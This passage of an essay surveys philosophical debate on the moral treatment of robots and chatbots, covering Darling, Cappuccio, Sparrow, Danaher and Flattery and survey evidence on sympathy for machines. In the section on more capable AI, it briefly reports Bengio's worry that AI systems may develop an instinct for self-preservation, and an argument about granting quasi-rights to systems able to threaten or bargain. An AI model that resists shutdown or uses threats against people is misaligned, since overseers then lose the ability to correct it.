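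Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 people in the United States descriptions of two artificial beings and asked directly which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant made 13 choices. The descriptions varied at random on seven features from a list of eleven, so the researchers could estimate each feature's effect separately.

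Participants were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose a being that acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" than one that did not do so at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, recognising emotions and cooperating with humans about 18 each, and having a humanlike body 16. Trying to avoid damage added only 12, and using human language 11. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and reserve most of their concern for machines that seem well disposed towards them. They also cite an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and others, in which people were more hesitant to switch off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one.

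Participants had to pick one being from each pair, so the results rank artificial beings without showing that people think it wrong to harm any of them. The choices were also hypothetical. Even so, the ranking poses a problem for basing law on public feeling. Trying to avoid damage is the feature on the list that most resembles an animal's reaction to pain, yet it counted for about half as much as good moral conduct. A law based on these sympathies would favour charming robots, and the companies that design and name them would strongly influence which ones it covered.

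Darling and Cappuccio agree that cruelty to a robot is bad for the person who commits it, but they disagree about whether to ban it. Cappuccio doubts that bans make anyone more virtuous and would leave private conduct to advice and good examples. Darling's proposal could be justified even if it didn't make people virtuous, because laws against cruelty to animals also express what a society condemns and restrain people who wouldn't follow advice.

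Such a law could also avoid one difficulty that Cappuccio and his co-authors see in treating robots with more care. In many countries an owner may have a healthy dog put down but may not beat it to death. A robot law could similarly let people recycle their robots but not torture them. Telling the two apart would be hard, though. Courts can ask how much an animal suffered, but with a robot they would have to judge how the act looked or what the owner meant by it. Cappuccio and his co-authors think such judgements depend too much on circumstances for any general rule.

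The man who kicked Spot would probably have nothing to fear from Darling's law, because animal cruelty laws usually make exceptions for legitimate testing. Participants in the 2024 experiment seem to have made a similar allowance, since they were about 8 points less likely to choose a being used for scientific experiments than a social companion. The owner who kicks his robot dog every evening would be more likely to face prosecution. Darling's approach also gives more weight than Cappuccio's to the viewers' distress, as a sign of what the public is prepared to protect.

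### Cappuccio's creatures and Navon's servants

Cappuccio has also looked for a role for robots that avoids the choice between slave and companion. In *Virtuous social robots, value creation, and social recognition theory*, he compares them to works of art, which people create partly to reflect human life. He wants designers to give each robot its own needs and a personality that reflects its history with its user, so that no other robot could replace it. It should be able to express preferences and decline some requests. In *Pinocchio Doctrine*, he calls such robots "proto-creatures" and argues that an ideal creator welcomes a creature's independence, as Geppetto would welcome his puppet's. He still denies them rights, because people own them as tools.

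Bryson would reject nearly all of this, since she wants robots to be replaceable so that nobody will hesitate to sacrifice one. She allows that if a robot were a unique work of art, people would have the same obligations to it as to other art. Cappuccio would in effect design every companion robot to fit that exception.

The ability to decline requests is the most useful part of the proposal because it addresses obedience directly. An owner whose robot sometimes refuses has to adjust to it a little, as the shepherd does to the dog. But the manufacturer decides what the robot will refuse, and customers may well prefer a competitor's more compliant model.

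Navon, a scholar of Jewish philosophy, would keep robots as servants but improve how their owners behave. The medieval philosopher Maimonides accepted that the law allowed slavery, but he told masters to feed their servants before themselves, never to humiliate them, and to listen to their complaints. Navon rejects human slavery and applies Maimonides' rules to the treatment of robots. The "virtuous servant owner" says please and thank you and never shouts at the robot or hits it, and the robot calmly objects to abuse.

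Calling the robot a "servant", or even a "slave", is meant to stop its owner from mistaking it for a friend. If he began to think of the robot as a person, he would have to think of himself as a slaveholder. Navon expects him to recoil from that and remember that the robot is a machine.

This depends on the owner continuing to find the idea repugnant. Navon quotes Frederick Douglass's account of a kind woman who turned cruel after she became a slaveholder. Navon blames the customs for treating slaves more than ownership itself. But Douglass's story also shows that people can get used to being masters. Once a robot's owner has got used to it, the word will no longer remind him of anything. Good manners also leave the entitlement problem largely unsolved, except where the robot objects.

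### Danaher: judging robots by what they do

Bryson, Darling and Cappuccio all treat present robots as things that nobody can wrong directly. John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of Galway, thinks that a robot could have direct moral standing and that people should decide the matter by looking at its behaviour. His ethical behaviourism runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so people rely on behaviour to judge whether humans and animals have the inner states that matter morally.
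2. If a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being that people agree has moral status, they should therefore give the robot the same status.
3. Robots could come to behave in this way.
4. So robots could have moral status, and people could owe them something directly.

Danaher thinks behaviour is sufficient evidence of inner states, which may be what matters in the end. He doesn't say that behaviour itself makes suffering bad. His view also differs from Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's, because a robot that met his standard would have moral status even in a community that treated it as a tool.

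The philosopher Jilles Smids objects that behaviour is evidence of a mind only when a mind is the best explanation of it. Pain is a good explanation of a dog's yelp, partly because dogs have nervous systems like ours and share an evolutionary history with us, but the best explanation of a robot's yelp may be that someone programmed it to yelp. People would then be wrong to ignore what they know about how the robot works.

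An ethical behaviourist can reply that a mechanical explanation doesn't rule out a mental one. A neuroscientist might one day trace every step that leads to a dog's yelp, and the dog would still be in pain. Most people also wouldn't withdraw a friend's moral status on learning that the friend had an unusual origin. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that machinery excludes feeling, but it doesn't fully answer Smids, because a recorded yelp has a rival explanation that the friend's behaviour lacks. On his view, behaviour still counts as evidence, but people have to weigh it with what they know about the robot's design.

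Spot falls well short of Danaher's standard. It recovered its balance after the kick, as a dog might, but it did not yelp, nurse a leg or avoid the man afterwards, so by that standard the man did not wrong it. If a later robot did all of these things and otherwise behaved like a dog, Danaher would have to say that kicking the robot wronged it, regardless of the effect on anyone's character.

### What more capable AI changes

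Danaher's argument was easier to set aside when no machine behaved much like a person. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* notes that AI systems now show some of the markers that people associate with moral patiency, such as sophisticated cognition. Even people who work on AI welfare tend to doubt that these systems are moral patients. The systems usually lack other markers, such as embodiment and continual learning, but a company could supply embodiment by putting a capable model in a robot.

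Danaher therefore has to say how much similarity is enough. A chatbot may converse like a person but resemble one in few other ways. If conversation is enough, people already have moral duties to many chatbots. If a robot has to match a human or a dog in nearly everything, the theory offers little guidance about the machines people actually use. Smids's objection also applies in a new form, because these models learn from huge amounts of human writing and could talk convincingly about pain without feeling any.

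Cappuccio's denial of robot rights is also open to challenge. His and his co-authors' point about sentience still stands, but their 2019 prediction that robots would hardly make autonomous decisions any time soon has held up poorly. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) argues that, without credible methods of control, giving "quasi-rights" to increasingly autonomous systems that can threaten or bargain would be a rational way to reduce the risk of conflict. These rights would not depend on the dignity or special status that Cappuccio thinks rights imply. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a similar fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. As *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* recounts, he warned that legal rights might stop people from shutting down systems that may already be developing an instinct for self-preservation.

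Cappuccio's denial of rights also relied on the consensus that robots are tools, and that consensus may not last. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) describes a future in which some people bond with AI systems and come to believe they are conscious, while others find the idea absurd. If moral standing comes from social practice, as Cappuccio and his co-authors partly accept, they have no clear answer about rights in a society that is divided in this way.

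Their case for moral consideration is much more secure, because it never depended on what machines lack. A more capable robot draws stronger social responses from its user, and its obedience is more flattering. How owners treat a robot can affect their own habits even if it feels nothing, and they have a further reason to treat it well if it turns out to feel something.

Cappuccio wants robots to be able to decline requests, partly because of how unlimited obedience affects their owners. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has raised a similar possibility, "model exit rights", in connection with the welfare of the models themselves.

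## Criticisms of the virtue-based account, and the replies

### Why be considerate to something that feels nothing?

Cappuccio and his co-authors consider an objection based on practical wisdom. Telling a robot dog from a real one takes very little of this wisdom. The owner of a robot dog knows that it feels nothing, so she seems to have no reason to be considerate to it, whatever she feels. If she is considerate anyway, she is apparently ignoring something she knows.

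Cappuccio and colleagues reply that this view of wisdom is too intellectual. People can guide their moral habits through practice but cannot switch them on and off. Good judgement also depends on these habits, because people often notice that someone needs help by feeling moved. The habits are closely connected, so the co-authors warn that suppressing sympathy for robots could reduce people's empathy.

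People seem to keep their feelings for robots even when they know that robots are machines. *Flattery* mentions soldiers who wanted their damaged robots repaired rather than replaced. The claim that suppressing sympathy for robots makes people colder towards other people has less support. Cappuccio and his co-authors cite research on how deeply rooted anthropomorphism is in human social thinking, but that research does not show that resisting it with robots has this effect.

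Even if both claims are true, they only explain why a wise owner would keep feeling sympathy and why she should not fight it, not why she should act on it. Someone standing on a glass floor high above a street may feel afraid even though she knows the glass will hold. The fear is useful elsewhere, and she would be foolish to train it away, but it gives her no reason to stay off the glass.

The feeling becomes a reason only if mistreating the robot damages the owner's character, as Cappuccio and his co-authors also claim. That claim is plausible only for some owners. An actor who stabs a colleague with a rubber knife every night repeats a violent gesture without becoming violent. Cappuccio and his co-authors can explain why, since they think vice develops when a person takes an abusive or domineering stance and finds it rewarding. Knowing that the robot is a machine may therefore protect the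 character of an owner who shoves it aside to reach the door, but it does little for one who enjoys making it cower, because he enjoys this despite knowing that it is a machine.

### Sparrow's asymmetry

In 2018 Cappuccio helped to invite Robert Sparrow to speak at a workshop in Sydney, and the talk became *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020). Sparrow accepts only half of Cappuccio's position, arguing that people can show real vice in how they treat robots but hardly ever real virtue. He imagines a man who flies into a rage at a lifelike robot dog and "kills" it with a baseball bat. Most people would think badly of this man, even if he had bought the robot for that purpose. But Sparrow finds nothing to admire in an owner who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats.

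Sparrow defends this difference partly by arguing that virtue is precarious. As Aristotle noted, there are more ways to go wrong than to go right, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be false than an apparent vice. Overlooking a vice also does more damage, because a vicious person whom nobody criticises will probably carry on. People are therefore right to be slower to praise than to blame. Sparrow sees the same pattern in failed attempts, which matter here because kindness to a robot can never succeed in helping it. A bungled murder attempt is nearly as bad as murder, but when someone's attempt to help is hopelessly incompetent, people start to doubt that he cared.

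Sparrow admits that this only reduces the credit the kind owner deserves. To deny her any credit, he appeals to practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought every virtue required. Kindness aims at the welfare of people and other sentient creatures, and a wise person knows that a robot has no welfare to improve. Cruelty requires no such wisdom, since a person can be badly confused about the world and still be cruel.

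Sparrow makes an exception for reasonable mistakes. Someone who could not have known that a dog was a robot might show real kindness to it, although Sparrow leaves open whether wisdom depends on the facts or on what the person could have known. He also gives some credit for spontaneous reactions to what a robot represents. A viewer who winced at the Spot video may have shown a real concern for dogs. But Sparrow finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real ones.

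The comparison with failed attempts does not fit the usual case. A failed murderer wanted his victim dead, but a man who kicks a robot he knows to be a machine is not trying to cause pain. If he is cruel, it is because he enjoys the appearance of suffering. But the owner with the treats enjoys the appearance of contentment, and one can ask why that shows nothing good about her. Sparrow has to answer that she is substituting a representation for reality, so his explanation depends almost entirely on practical wisdom.

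In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) replies that vice requires knowledge too. A vicious person does wrong deliberately, which probably requires knowing what would harm his victim and that harming it is bad. This overstates the case, because a person can be malicious despite a lot of ignorance. A woman who sticks pins in a doll to hurt her neighbour is malicious, even though she is wrong about what the pins will do. Likewise, a woman who strokes the doll to cure her neighbour seems kind, if foolish. So Coeckelbergh may be right that virtue and vice are symmetrical, but perhaps because neither requires much knowledge of how the world works.

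Coeckelbergh also thinks that Sparrow gives up one of the main attractions of virtue ethics, which is that it lets people judge a man who kicks a robot without first settling what the robot is. If kindness counts only when the recipient can benefit, as Sparrow says, the recipient's properties matter again. This is a drawback, but Sparrow can probably accept it, since few people doubt that today's robot dogs feel nothing.

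Sparrow regretted not testing how many people share his intuitions. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, later did so with 146 adults in the United States. They wrote or adapted 40 short stories about people's treatment of robots, at ten levels from clearly wrong to clearly right. Each participant read four stories from one level and rated the character's virtue and the permissibility of the act on ten-point scales. The average virtue score was about 3.1 for the worst conduct and 7.9 for the best, about equally far from the midpoint of 5.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that participants praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty.

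Answers to the three questions about permissibility were inconsistent (the reliability coefficient was only 0.288), so the exact relationship between the two sets of ratings is uncertain. The experiment cannot refute Sparrow's main claim, which is about how people *should* judge, but it does undercut his impression, based on audiences at his talks, that the asymmetry is fairly widely shared.

### Can people train virtue on robots?

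This dispute matters for virtuous robotics, Cappuccio's later project on robots that help people improve themselves. UNSW describes the robot as a mirror and a coach that reminds and encourages users but leaves moral decisions to them, because robots don't understand social situations well enough. Cappuccio hopes such robots could encourage generosity and compassion, and also help people control their smoking, drinking or diet. Sparrow is much less hopeful. He writes that "our dreams of virtue cannot make us virtuous", and thinks engineers can at most reduce the risk that robots lead people astray.

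His objection applies to only part of the proposal. A man who puts down a cigarette because a robot reminded him has really resisted the urge to smoke. He is the one who benefits, so he has not mistaken the robot for something that can benefit. The objection is more serious when people practise compassion on the robot itself, as children with autism do with the robot that protests when they hit it.

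Coeckelbergh defends this kind of practice by comparing it to training in a flight simulator. A person could practise kindness on a robot to be kind to people later. She would have no illusions about the robot, and planning her own training would take some practical wisdom. He also doubts that anyone can draw a strict line between training and the real thing, and he sees little reason to call it mere rehearsal if she does the same things she would do with a person.

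Sparrow could accept most of this. He says he does not deny that someone could become kind by practising on a robot. He denies that the practice is already kindness, much as a pilot gets no credit for carrying passengers in a simulator. In his remark about dreams of virtue, he therefore claims more than his argument supports.

Practising virtue is especially hard to distinguish from really exercising it in the case of children. Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, argue that children treat friendship as exploratory play, and that this play helps them acquire virtues. A robot cannot be a friend in Aristotle's full sense, but they think it can still let a child exercise virtues.

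Sparrow and Cappuccio disagree less than they seem to, because Sparrow considers only what conduct reveals about a person, while Cappuccio also considers its effects. The owner who gives her robot dog treats may reveal nothing admirable about herself, but her routine could still be worthwhile if it made her more attentive to living creatures. Sparrow acknowledges that if people's treatment of robots does carry over to living creatures, there may be a case for designing robots that encourage kindness, though cruelty would presumably carry over as well.

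### The evidence on carry-over

Long-term studies were still missing in 2019, and it was unclear what they should measure. In ISPR's *Call* (2018) for contributions to a journal issue on virtuous robotics, the organisers asked how to track changes in people's dispositions during and after contact with robots. In 2023, Flattery knew of no study showing a causal link between treating robots badly and treating people badly.

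He turns to research on video games and on cruelty to animals. In 2020 the American Psychological Association reviewed studies of violent video games and reported an association with more aggressive behaviour and less empathy. Other researchers have found no such link, and nobody has shown conclusively that the games cause serious violence. Flattery points out that this would be hard to show, since no ethics board would approve an experiment to test whether players go on to assault someone. Sparrow describes two academic camps, each sure of its own view and scornful of the other. The sceptics stress the lack of evidence that violent media affect national crime rates. This unresolved dispute is the main reason he wants an argument that does not depend on carry-over.

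Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a better comparison, because robots and animals both have bodies and react visibly to mistreatment. Studies have found that violence towards animals and violence towards people are correlated. This does not show that one causes the other, because a lack of empathy could explain both. Flattery replies that abusing animals would probably entrench that lack of empathy, which is reasonable but unproven.

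The comparison with animals probably exaggerates the danger from robots. Someone who tortures a dog knows that it is in pain and carries on, while someone who kicks a robot dog has much less reluctance to overcome. The comparison with video games may understate the danger, because a figure on a screen is less vivid than a machine in the room. If so, the effect of robots lies somewhere between that of animal cruelty and that of video games, but researchers have not settled whether either of these causes the harm attributed to it.

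Sparrow also argues that roboticists who promote robots as teachers cannot easily dismiss the worry about cruelty, because they already assume that what people learn from a robot will change how they behave elsewhere. This is a good reply to complacent roboticists, but some lessons may carry over better than others. Arithmetic learned from a robot still applies at school, but a child who learns to order a robot about will meet classmates who object.

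Researchers could test part of Cappuccio's account without waiting for anyone to become violent. They could randomly assign families either an obedient robot or one that objects to rudeness, and record how family members speak to each other over a year. This would test whether obedient robots foster the sense of entitlement that Cappuccio and his co-authors consider the most likely route to corruption. The study would miss a vice that never affected anyone else, but such a vice would be very hard to detect anyway.

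### Chatbots without bodies

Cappuccio and his co-authors include digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa among the technologies that can make a user feel recognised, although they think physical agents do this especially well. Much of their account of recognition applies at least as well to companion chatbots. A chatbot can praise its user, ask about his day and take his side in a quarrel, which probably confirms his view of himself more than a robot dog's wagging tail would. The user also doesn't have to give anything in return. The worry about entitlement therefore extends easily to chatbots, except where they refuse requests or disagree.

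The worry about cruelty seems to extend to chatbots too, even though nobody can kick one, because people hurt each other with words far more often than with kicks, and many of those words are typed. A person who insults a chatbot makes the same movements, on the same screen, as a person who insults a stranger online, so a chat window is an unusually good simulator if simulators work because they resemble the real thing.

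It could still matter that chatbots have no bodies. Eduardo Sandoval, a roboticist who worked with Cappuccio on virtuous robotics, told UNSW that social robots are probably the second-best way to cultivate virtue, after human company, and better than phone apps. His own trial of exercise and meditation apps is very little evidence, and such apps are quite unlike a chatbot that holds a conversation. Flattery prefers the evidence about animals partly because robots have bodies, so anyone who extends his argument to chatbots has to rely more on the disputed evidence about video games.

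### Flattery: why build such robots at all?

Flattery mostly defends the Kant-inspired argument, which he applies to "sentient-like" robots, those that look and behave as if they could feel. He thinks that if mistreating these robots makes people more likely to mistreat humans, societies have a reason to protect them through laws or social norms. One objection is that the same reasoning would justify banning a third drink, or stressful jobs such as policing. Flattery answers that many moral principles raise this problem, and that deciding how much morality to turn into law is always difficult. Cappuccio largely avoids the problem because he prefers advice to bans.

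Flattery adds his own concern that people can choose whether to make robots, whereas Kant had to accept that dogs exist. If robots that seem sentient could make people behave worse, the obvious precaution is to make fewer of them, and protecting them comes second. He proposes a design principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", which goes further than asking designers to be open about how a robot works. A transparent panel over the circuits may keep users from forming false beliefs, but people would probably still react when the robot whimpered. He allows exceptions for robots that provide important health care, and perhaps for some that improve people's character.

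Flattery's concern applies to much of Cappuccio's paper, though Flattery does not discuss it. If an obedient robot makes its owner imperious, the damage to the owner is a reason not to build it, even if nobody else suffers. The concern is much weaker against Sparrow's claim that cruelty to a robot reveals a vice, because a robot that only brings out existing cruelty has not made anyone worse.

Cappuccio's best reply is that lifelike robots also give people opportunities to practise virtue, so designers have to weigh the benefits against the risks. This reply depends on good habits, as well as bad ones, carrying over from robots to people. If only bad habits carried over, Flattery's principle would be hard to reject, except where a patient or a child needs a robot they can trust.

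### Does character exist?

The argument assumes that people have fairly stable characters, which their treatment of robots can damage or improve. The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted this. He argued from psychological experiments that circumstances explain people's conduct better than character does, and that character traits may not exist at all. Defenders of this view, known as situationism, often cite Milgram's obedience experiments, in which many ordinary people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. If Harman is right, a man who kicks his robot dog every evening does so because of his circumstances, such as a bad job, and is not developing a vice.

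Cappuccio and his co-authors answer with a distinction that the philosopher Nafsika Athanassoulis used against Harman. Aristotle separated the virtuous person from the *continent* one, who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise, and the vicious person from the *incontinent* one, who does wrong against his better judgement. Researchers who record only behaviour cannot tell either pair apart. Many of Milgram's participants were visibly distressed as they gave the shocks, which looks more like incontinence than cruelty.

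Cappuccio and his co-authors concede that character can be fragmented, so they claim only that dispositions are "relatively stable and locally consistent". This preserves the idea of character traits but weakens the case that people's treatment of robots carries over to their treatment of other people. If traits are local, a man could reliably be brutal to robots and gentle with his children. The co-authors can reply that habits spread between similar situations. Carry-over should then be strongest for humanlike companions at home and weakest for a four-legged prototype in a company corridor.

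Their advice to designers does not depend on Harman being wrong about how much circumstances shape conduct, because a robot's behaviour is one of those circumstances. A robot that objects when its owner shouts might get him to stop, even if it does not improve his character.
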